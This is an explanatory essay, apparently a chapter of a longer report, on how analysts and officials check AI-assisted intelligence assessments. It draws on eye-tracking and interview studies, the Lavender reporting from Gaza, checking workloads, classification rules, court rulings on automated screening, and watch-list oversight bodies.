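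They opened the matrix 279 times, nearly always to compare the first offence with a single other one. Woodhams and colleagues conclude that analysts frequently checked the software's suggestions by their traditional method. That is fair for the group, but the individuals differed enormously:

| Analyst | Minutes with matrix open, session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 17 | 21 |
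| 2 | 8 | 7 | 4 |
| 3 | 78 | 60 | 89 |
| 4 | 47 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 7 | 8 | absent |
| 6 | 129 | 72 | absent |

Analyst 4 opened the matrix once in each of the later sessions, for less than 20 seconds. The analyst may have switched to the agency's other databases, which the eye-tracker didn't cover, or may have largely stopped checking.

The average viewing of the matrix was shorter in the second session than in the first, and slightly shorter again in the third. Woodhams and colleagues attribute this partly to growing familiarity, but the last drop is misleading because Analyst 6, who tended to study the matrix at length, missed the third session. Among the four analysts who attended all three sessions, the average viewing rose from 1.2 minutes in the second to 1.6 in the third.

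Some of the study's best evidence came from a software fault that put wrong data in another part of the screen, a chart comparing offences on the five features. The analysts noticed and told the researchers, who had to discard the results for the chart. Trained people who have other records to hand can therefore catch a faulty display, although the study doesn't establish how many of the analysts noticed or how quickly.

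The study has no results on whether the analysts found the linked offences, and nobody worked without the software for comparison. It is good evidence that these analysts checked, but not that checking improved their decisions. They were also volunteers, working with their chins on a rest while two researchers took notes, which would make most people more diligent than usual. There were only six of them. Even if all six had checked everything thoroughly and had been a random sample, as many as 39% of analysts might not do so (at 95% confidence). The agency helped fund the research, and some of its staff are co-authors.

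The matrix describes offences as the database records them, so it can reveal a bad prediction but not a false record. Similarly, checking the port's 75% estimate against Reports A, B and C would not show whether the reports themselves were false.

### Senior officials and corroboration

Other researchers have studied the people who read assessments. *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024) examines "AI-enriched intelligence", meaning findings that machine learning or a language model helped to produce. Two British intelligence bodies, the Joint Intelligence Organisation and GCHQ, commissioned it from the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI.

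Between June 2023 and January 2024, the researchers held interviews and focus groups with 30 analysts, assessment staff and other officials. They also ran an exercise in which 16 senior officials faced a fictional threat to an election and received results from an imaginary but technically plausible classifier.

The officials scrutinised results from AI much more than they normally would other intelligence. They were more willing to trust these results when sources that didn't involve AI, and that a person could interpret, supported the same conclusion. They had more confidence in software to detect that something had happened than to explain why. They thought an AI result alone could justify an investigation but not a high-stakes action.

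Asking for corroboration is sensible, but in the port case it could lead an official to count the same evidence twice. An official who distrusted the 75% estimate might ask for reports that a person could read, and the service could supply Reports A, B and C, all of which System H had already used. If the official treated Report A as new evidence and tripled the odds again, they would rise from 3 to 1 to 9 to 1, a 90% chance, or "very likely". Real corroboration would have to come from something System H hadn't used, such as camera footage of the two men. A reader can only ask for that if the assessment lists the evidence the software has already counted.

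Most people consulted thought that a finished report usually needed to tell its reader only that AI had been used. One said that a report had failed if the reader needed any skill to interpret it. Hughes and colleagues therefore recommend presenting information in layers, with a plain assessment on top and technical details available on request. Analysts would reduce a model's test results to two measures, its accuracy and its past consistency, and combine them into a single rating of statistical confidence.

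A rating of this kind would suit a minister with little time. But it describes how well a model generally performs, and System H could have a good record and still be badly wrong about the port. The port assessment turns on one assumption behind one estimate. That assumption would probably appear in the lower layer, and only a minority of the officials in the exercise asked for technical detail.

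The exercise is weaker evidence than 16 independent opinions would be, because the participants all heard the same three experts and discussed the case together. Those with technical knowledge led the conversation and left others out of parts of it. One official admitted to knowing too little about AI to feel confident making a decision.

The researchers also warn that people may behave differently when they know someone is observing them. Most of the results are officials' own statements of what they would need, and Hood's experiments found that professionals misjudged how much they relied on AI. The fieldwork is nearly three years old, and Hughes and colleagues expected officials to demand less assurance as AI became familiar.

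### What analysts learn by talking

*Preliminary Perspectives on Information Passing in the Intelligence Community* (Block, Bookner and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with American analysts at a data-science conference in North Carolina in the summer of 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. The participants had between six months and 26 years of experience in fields such as intercepted communications, languages and satellite imagery. The researchers had planned to interview eight to ten people. They made no recordings, and some findings came up in only one interview.

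Analysts repeatedly said they had too much to read. Finished reports could "die" in a database because the people who needed them received no notification or missed it. Colleagues made up for this by calling each other, talking over cubicle walls, and walking interested readers through new reports.

None of these conversations would appear in System H's log. If an analyst mentioned on the phone that the foreign service often repeats what it receives in exchanges, that would be the most useful fact in the port case, but the software would never have it unless somebody typed it in. Relying on conversation also causes trouble with corrections, because if the agency withdrew Report A, the news might reach only the people its author thought to call.

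Block and colleagues had also heard that the number of reports analysts issue affects their chances of promotion, though they treat this as an anecdote. If it is true, an analyst who spends an afternoon tracing one report's origin has less time to issue reports and so a lower chance of promotion.

### The Lavender reports

The best-known account of hurried approval is *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation into Israel's war in Gaza for +972 Magazine and Local Call. It draws on anonymous interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. The officers said that a system called Lavender scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be an active militant. At its peak, it marked about 37,000 people as potential targets.

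A senior officer, identified as B., described spending 20 seconds on each target and handling dozens a day. Officers told Abraham that for alleged junior militants, the only identity check was whether the person was a man, since the armed groups had no women in their military wings. Officers could check this by listening to the person's voice. A separate estimate of civilian harm followed.

That check would detect a woman the system had marked by mistake, but not a man. According to B., most mistakes arose when a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or another man, and any of them would pass the check.

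The officers said the army had approved general use of the list about two weeks into the war. Staff had checked several hundred marked people by hand and found that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. If that rate applied to all 37,000, about 3,700 would have been marked wrongly. The real number could be higher, because a check at one cut-off score can't establish the error rate at a lower one. B. described lowering the cut-off on days when there weren't enough targets, which brought in police and civil defence workers.

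It is less clear what evidence the officers could see. They told Abraham that nobody required them to examine the raw intelligence or find out why Lavender had chosen a person. Dwoskin's Washington Post investigation, *Israel Built An 'AI Factory' For War. It Unleashed It In Gaza* (2024), reports that an analyst could double-click on a prediction to see the information behind it, but this passage describes the intelligence unit's software in general and may not apply to Lavender.

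Senior commanders, however, did not learn whether a recommendation came from an algorithm or from human sources. One former official doubted that even the people who wrote the reports knew. Analysts may therefore have had a link from a prediction to its evidence on their screens that was lost when the assessment passed to the next level up.

The Washington Post also describes a much wider range of practice. Its sources said vetting a target took from three minutes to five hours. Before the war, a prediction from Lavender needed two pieces of human-derived intelligence to support it, and two people said the army cut this to one when the war began. A soldier said poorly trained colleagues had sometimes attacked people without corroborating the prediction at all.

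### The military's reply, and how far to believe each side

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejected this account in a reply to the Guardian. It denied using any AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether a person is one, and described Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence. The IDF (2024) published a longer statement in June 2024 and last updated it in October 2026. Under its procedures, a trained analyst must examine each target independently, an authorised intelligence officer must approve the identification, and an operational commander decides whether to strike. A person's presence in the database can't be the only reason for making them a target.

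Much of this describes what the rules require, while the officers describe what people did in the first weeks of the war, so both could be accurate. The statements contain no figures for how long analysts spent on each person or how many suggestions they rejected. If the military kept logs showing when each analyst opened a file, which records they read and when they approved it, those logs could settle much of the dispute.

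The two sides contradict each other on whether Lavender makes predictions, and the evidence favours the officers, who say it does. Three people described its scores to the Post. Abraham also obtained footage of a 2023 lecture by an Israeli commander, who described ranking people by their similarity to known militants and choosing a threshold. The commander didn't name the system.

The 20-second figure comes from one officer. Several of Abraham's sources and one of the Post's described the male-only check, which gives more support to the broader claim that checks were sometimes minimal. But because the sources are anonymous, a reader can't tell whether the same officer spoke to both publications. Fortune (2024) repeated the story but could not verify it, so its article does not add another source.

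In +972 Magazine's podcast *Uncovering the inner workings of an AI genocide*, Abraham says he wants at least three sources for a serious claim that rests only on testimony, and often gets four or five. He says his sources range from people who feel guilty to people who see nothing wrong with what they did. B. defended the statistical approach, and so had little reason to make the checks sound worse than they were. Still, officers who talk to a critical magazine are not a random sample, and their testimony can't establish how common the 20-second check was.

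### Why distrust may not lead to checking

These reports seem to conflict with *Black Box Warfare*, in which Israeli personnel were less willing to approve strikes recommended by a machine. Orders could explain much of the difference, because the officers told Abraham they were expected to treat Lavender's output essentially as an order. An officer's private doubts make little difference if asking about them isn't part of the procedure.

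The cases differed too. The 20-second check was for alleged junior militants, and one officer said that only senior commanders were worth an investigator's time. Participants in the experiment had no queue of targets and knew that researchers were watching. Officers in the war believed the system was right nine times out of ten, but the participants hadn't seen it perform that well. B. said that officers did more checks at first and dropped them as they came to rely on the system. Some officers may not have distrusted it at all. B., for example, preferred a statistical method to the judgment of a soldier who had just lost a friend.

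Time pressure is a further explanation, though people disagree about its source. B. described superiors shouting for more targets. *Global demand for Israel to finish the Gaza war* (Neustein, 2026), an opinion article defending the army, blames foreign governments for demanding a quick end to the fighting.

A lack of time can't be the whole explanation. Sixty 20-second checks take only 20 minutes. According to the Post, about 300 soldiers staffed the targeting centre early in the war. If each had spent eight hours a day vetting people, at an hour per person, they would have checked 37,000 names in just over two weeks. Many of them had other work, and an hour may not be enough to decide whether to kill someone. But the calculation suggests that the army's choices about what to require mattered at least as much as the size of the list.

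A log that lists an officer's name beside every target would make even brief approvals look like careful review, unless it also recorded how long each review took. Ben Daniel (2026) argues in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* that AI made mass bombing look like thousands of legally defensible decisions.

### The hours that checking takes

In many services the hours really would be the obstacle. Suppose that a system produces 200 assessments a day, each citing six sources, and that an analyst needs two minutes to read a source:

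200 × 6 × 2 = 2,400 minutes = 40 hours

Checking the assessments by hand would take five analysts working full eight-hour days. One analyst would have 2.4 minutes per assessment, enough to read one source and start on another. Hughes and colleagues warn that corroborating AI results by hand could use up the time the software saves.

Reading takes less time than tracing a report's source. Somebody would have to contact the foreign service to discover that Report B came from Report A. If each assessment needed one 15-minute call, the calls would add 50 hours a day.

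A service that can't afford this has to choose what to check. Suppose that 20 of the 200 assessments are wrong, and that reading all six sources exposes 80% of the wrong ones. Suppose also that software can pick out 40 assessments whose sources look suspiciously alike, and that half of the wrong ones are among them:

| What the analysts check | Hours a day | Wrong assessments found |
|---|---|---|
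| Every source of all 200 | 40 | 16 |
| Every source of 20 chosen at random | 4 | 1 or 2 |
| Every source of the 40 that look suspicious | 8 | 8 |
| Each assessment for 20 seconds, without opening its sources | 1.1 | Probably very few |

Checking the cases the software flags as suspicious finds about one mistake an hour, compared with 0.4 an hour for checking every case or a random selection. This advantage depends entirely on the software recognising suspicious cases, and System H's duplicate search missed the paraphrase in Report B.

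Random checks are still useful for measuring how often the system is wrong, including in cases that look fine. Checking 20 assessments a day for a month would give an estimate of the error rate accurate to within about three percentage points. However, random checks don't correct mistakes in the assessments that go unchecked. According to the officers, the Israeli army measured an error rate in this way and then accepted it. A service with one analyst free for eight hours could spend six hours on 30 suspicious assessments and two hours on 10 random ones.

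## Secrecy, oversight and the rights of people assessed

Even if the agency had logged every step of the port assessment, it couldn't show the log to most of the people with an interest in it. The armed group might kill the worker who provided the information in Report A if it identified them. The agency would therefore keep one full record and show each reader only part of it, and the withheld parts could include the facts needed to discover the mistake.

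### Cutting down a citation

ODNI's sourcing directive, ICD 206, lets agencies withhold source information in several ways:

- *Omitted elements.* An analyst can leave out parts of an endnote, such as a secret report's title, so that the note is no more secret than the main text. The rest must still let a reader with the right clearance find the source.
- *Tearlines.* Some reports include a less secret version below a line, for recipients to pass on. The endnotes go above the line, so they don't travel with it.
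- *Sanitised and downgraded copies.* Agencies edit these for readers with lower clearance. The copies should contain source information, but the agency modifies it to suit them, or removes it if necessary.
- *Public release.* The agency removes all source information before publication.

A sanitised endnote can keep a report's unclassified reference number even when everything else has been removed. In the port example, a sanitised copy might cite three reports by number alone. These would look like three sources, and the reader would no longer have the source descriptors, which held the only hint that just one report came from somebody with direct access.

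The agency must keep the complete product and every cut-down version. An inspector can then compare them and see which readers could not have noticed the problem.

### How secrecy passes from a source to a claim

A statement normally takes the highest classification of the information it draws on. This is one reason why an ICD 206 endnote has separate marks for the extracted information and for the whole document. Suppose that Report A is Top Secret because one paragraph describes the worker, while its paragraph about the guards is only Secret. Report B is Secret, and Report C is a public article:

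| Statement | What it draws on | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Two members of the group have asked about the guards' shifts. | Reports A, B and C | Secret |
| The same sentence, citing only the article | Report C | Unclassified |
| An attack is likely. | Reports A, B and C | Secret |
| All three reports come from one port worker. | The paragraph about the worker, and records of who passed the story on | Top Secret |

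The fact that would correct the 75% estimate is classified higher than the estimate itself, because it would expose the worker, the exchange with the foreign service, and the official who talked to a journalist. If software copied these classification markings along a provenance graph, readers cleared only for Secret would see the mistaken estimate but not the correction. Somebody would have to write a vaguer warning, such as "the three reports may share one origin", and get it approved for release at the Secret level. That warning would reveal little about the worker but still give readers enough reason to doubt the estimate.

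Even a heavily redacted citation can identify a source. Suppose the group obtains a copy in which the endnote for Report A reads only "port employee, March 3". The two men know whom they questioned. If they spoke to six people and only two work at the port, they can narrow the source to those two, and the date may show which one it was. Deleting the endnote might not protect the source if the sentence it supports contains a detail that the men mentioned to only one person. The agency therefore has to review the claim and its citation together.

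### What four readers would see

With more invented details, access to the port assessment might look like this:

| | Analyst on the case | Analyst with lower clearance | Inspector | One of the two men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate | 75%, "likely" | "Likely" | 75%, "likely" | Nothing |
| Report A | Text and source descriptor | Reference number | Text, and perhaps the worker's file | Nothing |
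| Report B | Text | Reference number | Text, if the foreign service's terms allow it | Nothing |
| Report C | Article | Article | Saved copy, if the agency still has it | Article, if he happens to read it |
| System H's log | What the screen displays | Nothing | All of it | Nothing |

The man sees almost nothing, although he knows better than any of the others why he asked about the shifts.

### Tracing information about Americans

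US agencies have special rules for information about "US persons", meaning citizens, permanent residents, and certain companies and associations. Interim guidance from the Intelligence Community (2024) applies those rules to *foundation models*, large general-purpose models such as language models. Under the guidance, agencies "should explore mechanisms" to mark information about US persons that a model returns, and any product containing it, so that a reviewer can trace the information to the model and activity that generated it.

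If one of the two men were American, a mark on his name in the draft would lead back to System H and the analyst's prompt, but not necessarily to Report A. The wording is also weak, because an agency could explore mechanisms, adopt none, and still have followed this passage. But Feldman (2026) argues in *The Collection Fallacy* that such guidance is close to mandatory in practice.

The guidance is firmer about models that an agency trains further on its own data. The rules on searching, keeping and sharing that data also apply to these models, and a prompt may count as a search. Feldman objects that the rules suit filing systems rather than models. Nobody can reliably remove one document's influence from a trained model without retraining it, so one document due for deletion might force an agency to discard the whole model. Feldman would exempt models that demonstrably don't reveal personal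 information, and judge them by what the user sees.

That might protect privacy, but it would do little for traceability. If System H had learned the worker's story in training, the story could raise its estimate, and a reviewer would have no document to check. Retrieval-augmented generation keeps the documents outside the model. Feldman thinks it fits the existing rules better but may perform worse than a model trained for the job. For threat assessments, being able to find the document seems worth some loss of performance.

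It is unclear whether the guidance still applies. Government lawyers were supposed to review it every six months, but Feldman found no public revision. The White House's June 2026 memorandum may have cancelled the guidance along with other Biden-era documents, but doesn't name it.

On November 21, 2026, however, the Intelligence Community's *SI Ethics* page still listed it, now as guidance on "Foundation SI Models". SI stands for "super intelligence", President Trump's new term for AI. *State Department orders staff to call AI 'super intelligence'* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026) reports that the order covers even emails and official titles. The new title therefore doesn't suggest that anyone has revised the guidance itself. The page also lists the governance framework that the June memorandum almost certainly cancelled, so being listed there is weak evidence that a document is in force.

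The older rules on US persons rest on a separate executive order and bind the agencies whether or not the guidance has lapsed. If it has, reviewers mainly lose the passage on tracing information to a model.

### Europe's ruling on passenger data

The most detailed court ruling on automated assessments of people concerns airline bookings. An EU directive requires national units to screen passengers' booking data for people who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. In July 2017, the human-rights group Ligue des droits humains asked Belgium's Constitutional Court to annul the Belgian law on passenger data. *A challenge to systematic and undifferentiated data collection through strategic litigation* explains that Belgium lets associations bring such cases without an affected person taking part. The court sent ten questions to the EU's highest court.

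The Court of Justice of the European Union (2022) upheld the directive but read it narrowly. The directive allows units to screen passengers against "pre-determined" criteria. The court held that this term excludes self-learning systems that can change their criteria, or the weight of each one, without human intervention or review. It added that nobody may be able to find out why such a system flagged a person, which could make human review pointless and deprive the person of an effective legal challenge.

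A model that is trained, tested and then frozen might meet the first objection, but it could still fail to meet the second if nobody could explain its matches. System H 3.2 would have this problem if its assumption that the reports were independent were hidden.

The court also set out what has to happen after a match:

- Staff must review each match themselves, using clear and objective criteria, and must not pass it on unless they find grounds for reasonable suspicion.
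- The screening criteria must cover exonerating circumstances as well as incriminating ones. At the port, that would mean looking for a job application as well as for questions about guards.
- The unit must document all its processing, including the human review.
- The person must be able to understand how the criteria and programs work, so as to decide whether to sue. At this stage the authorities can keep the criteria themselves secret.
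- In court, the judge must be able to examine all the grounds and evidence, including the criteria and the operation of the program. So must the person, except where there is a threat to state security.

The security exception limits what the person assessed can see, but not what a judge can see. In the port case, a judge could read Reports A and B even if the man couldn't.

The case affected the rules but didn't open any passenger's file, because no passenger was suing. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-817/19* (2022), a press release, states that countries can't apply the system to flights within the EU unless they face a genuine terrorist threat. The court also treated the directive's list of purposes as complete, and that list doesn't include general monitoring by intelligence services. The ruling is therefore strong authority on passenger screening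 but only a model for how a court might treat an intelligence service's own software.

### Reasons for a place on the No Fly List

In 2010, ten people sued the US government after airlines refused to let them board flights. They wanted to know whether and why they were on the No Fly List, and they wanted a fair chance to contest their listing. At the time, travellers who complained got a letter that neither confirmed nor denied that they were listed.

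According to the appeal court's opinion in *Kashem v. Barr* (Fisher, 2019), a lower court held in 2014 that the procedure was unconstitutional. The government changed it in 2015 and told several plaintiffs that they weren't on the list. Four American citizens who were still on it and pursued the case to the end received letters with reasons. Three letters were fairly detailed. One, for example, described what the man had allegedly told the FBI about weapons training in Somalia. The fourth letter gave only the government's "concerns about the nature and purpose" of the recipient's trip to Yemen in 2010. A judge saw further classified reasons in his case, but the man himself did not.

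The appeal court ruled for the government, finding that the procedures were adequate for these four men or that any failings had made no difference. It left open whether the procedures would be adequate in another case. All four men had disputed the allegations, but none had sent evidence with his reply. The ACLU, which represented them, objects on its page *Kashem et al v Barr et al* that the new process still denied them meaningful notice, evidence and a hearing.

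The opinion describes officials nominating people for the list and does not mention software scoring them, so the case is evidence about notice, not automation. It does show that a government can give fairly specific reasons in some security cases after years of giving none. A letter as short as the one about Yemen might even be enough at the port, because a man who read that the government had concerns about his visits there could reply that he was looking for work and enclose his application.

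The government can invoke the *state secrets privilege* to keep information out of a lawsuit. The Congressional Research Service's *Terrorist Databases and the No Fly List* (2016) names the privilege as one of the obstacles for people challenging watch lists.

### What oversight bodies have brought out

The US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reviews counterterrorism programmes, and its members can read classified files. In January 2025 it published a report on the wider terrorist watch list, from which the No Fly List is drawn. According to Just Security's *Oversight Board’s Watchlist Report Underscores Need for Major Overhaul*, the list included more than a million people, about 6,000 of them Americans, and the board recommended ways to make it more reliable. Two months later, the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, made 24 recommendations to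 seven agencies. HSToday's *GAO* reports that the recommendations concerned problems the list causes for individuals, including mistaken identity.

These bodies can also get rules released. In November 2025, the board's staff published an unclassified report on how the FBI uses public information. According to the preface quoted in beSpacific's *Use Of Open Source Information by the Federal Bureau of Investigation* (2025), the FBI had lifted restrictions on large parts of its internal policies at the board's request. The agencies concerned check every such report for accuracy and classified content before publication, so the board can't decide alone what the public learns from the secret material it can read.

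The board has also shrunk to one member. Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) says the board's access to classified data played a major role in exposing violations under Section 702, a surveillance law. The FBI has admitted misusing Section 702 data to search for people connected with the January 2021 Capitol riot and people arrested during the 2020 racial-justice protests. In April 2026 the remaining member issued a report supporting the law. A critic told Nextgov that the board no longer had the independence or the several members it was meant to have.

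### Weighing disclosure against secrecy

The case for secrecy is strongest for Report A, because a worker's life may depend on it. Future sources will also want to know that the service protects people. Secrecy also prevents evasion. In the earlier scoring example, the program referred anyone above 50, and each visit to the port added five points. A man who scored 55 could have avoided referral by skipping one visit if he had known the weights and the cut-off.

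Neither argument justifies telling him nothing. He doesn't need the weights or the worker's name to answer a concern about his visits. His answer could also be worth a lot to the service. Once the analyst has counted the worker's story only once, the odds of an attack are 1 to 3. Suppose that a genuine job application is five times as probable if no attack is coming:

1/3 × 1/5 = 1/15

The chance falls from 25% to about 6%, or "very unlikely". The service could get the same evidence from the port's personnel office without alerting him. If he is planning an attack, even a vague letter could lead him to change the date or the target. For an urgent warning, it is probably better to check quietly and notify the person later. A ban on flying can last for years, so the case for early notice is much stronger there.

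Governments can reply that cleared reviewers see what the public can't. Such review is a good answer to the source-protection problem, and the board's record on Section 702 shows that it can work, but it needs enough reviewers. At one hour per person, one reviewer working 2,000 hours a year would need three years to review the Americans on the watch list and 500 years to review everyone on it.

A reviewer with security clearance still hears only one side. An inspector could ask the foreign service where Report B came from and discover that it was a copy, which the man could never do himself. But the inspector wouldn't think to look for a job application unless somebody suggested it. A lawyer with clearance could argue the man's case, but if the lawyer couldn't tell him that his questions about the guards were the problem, the man might never mention the job.
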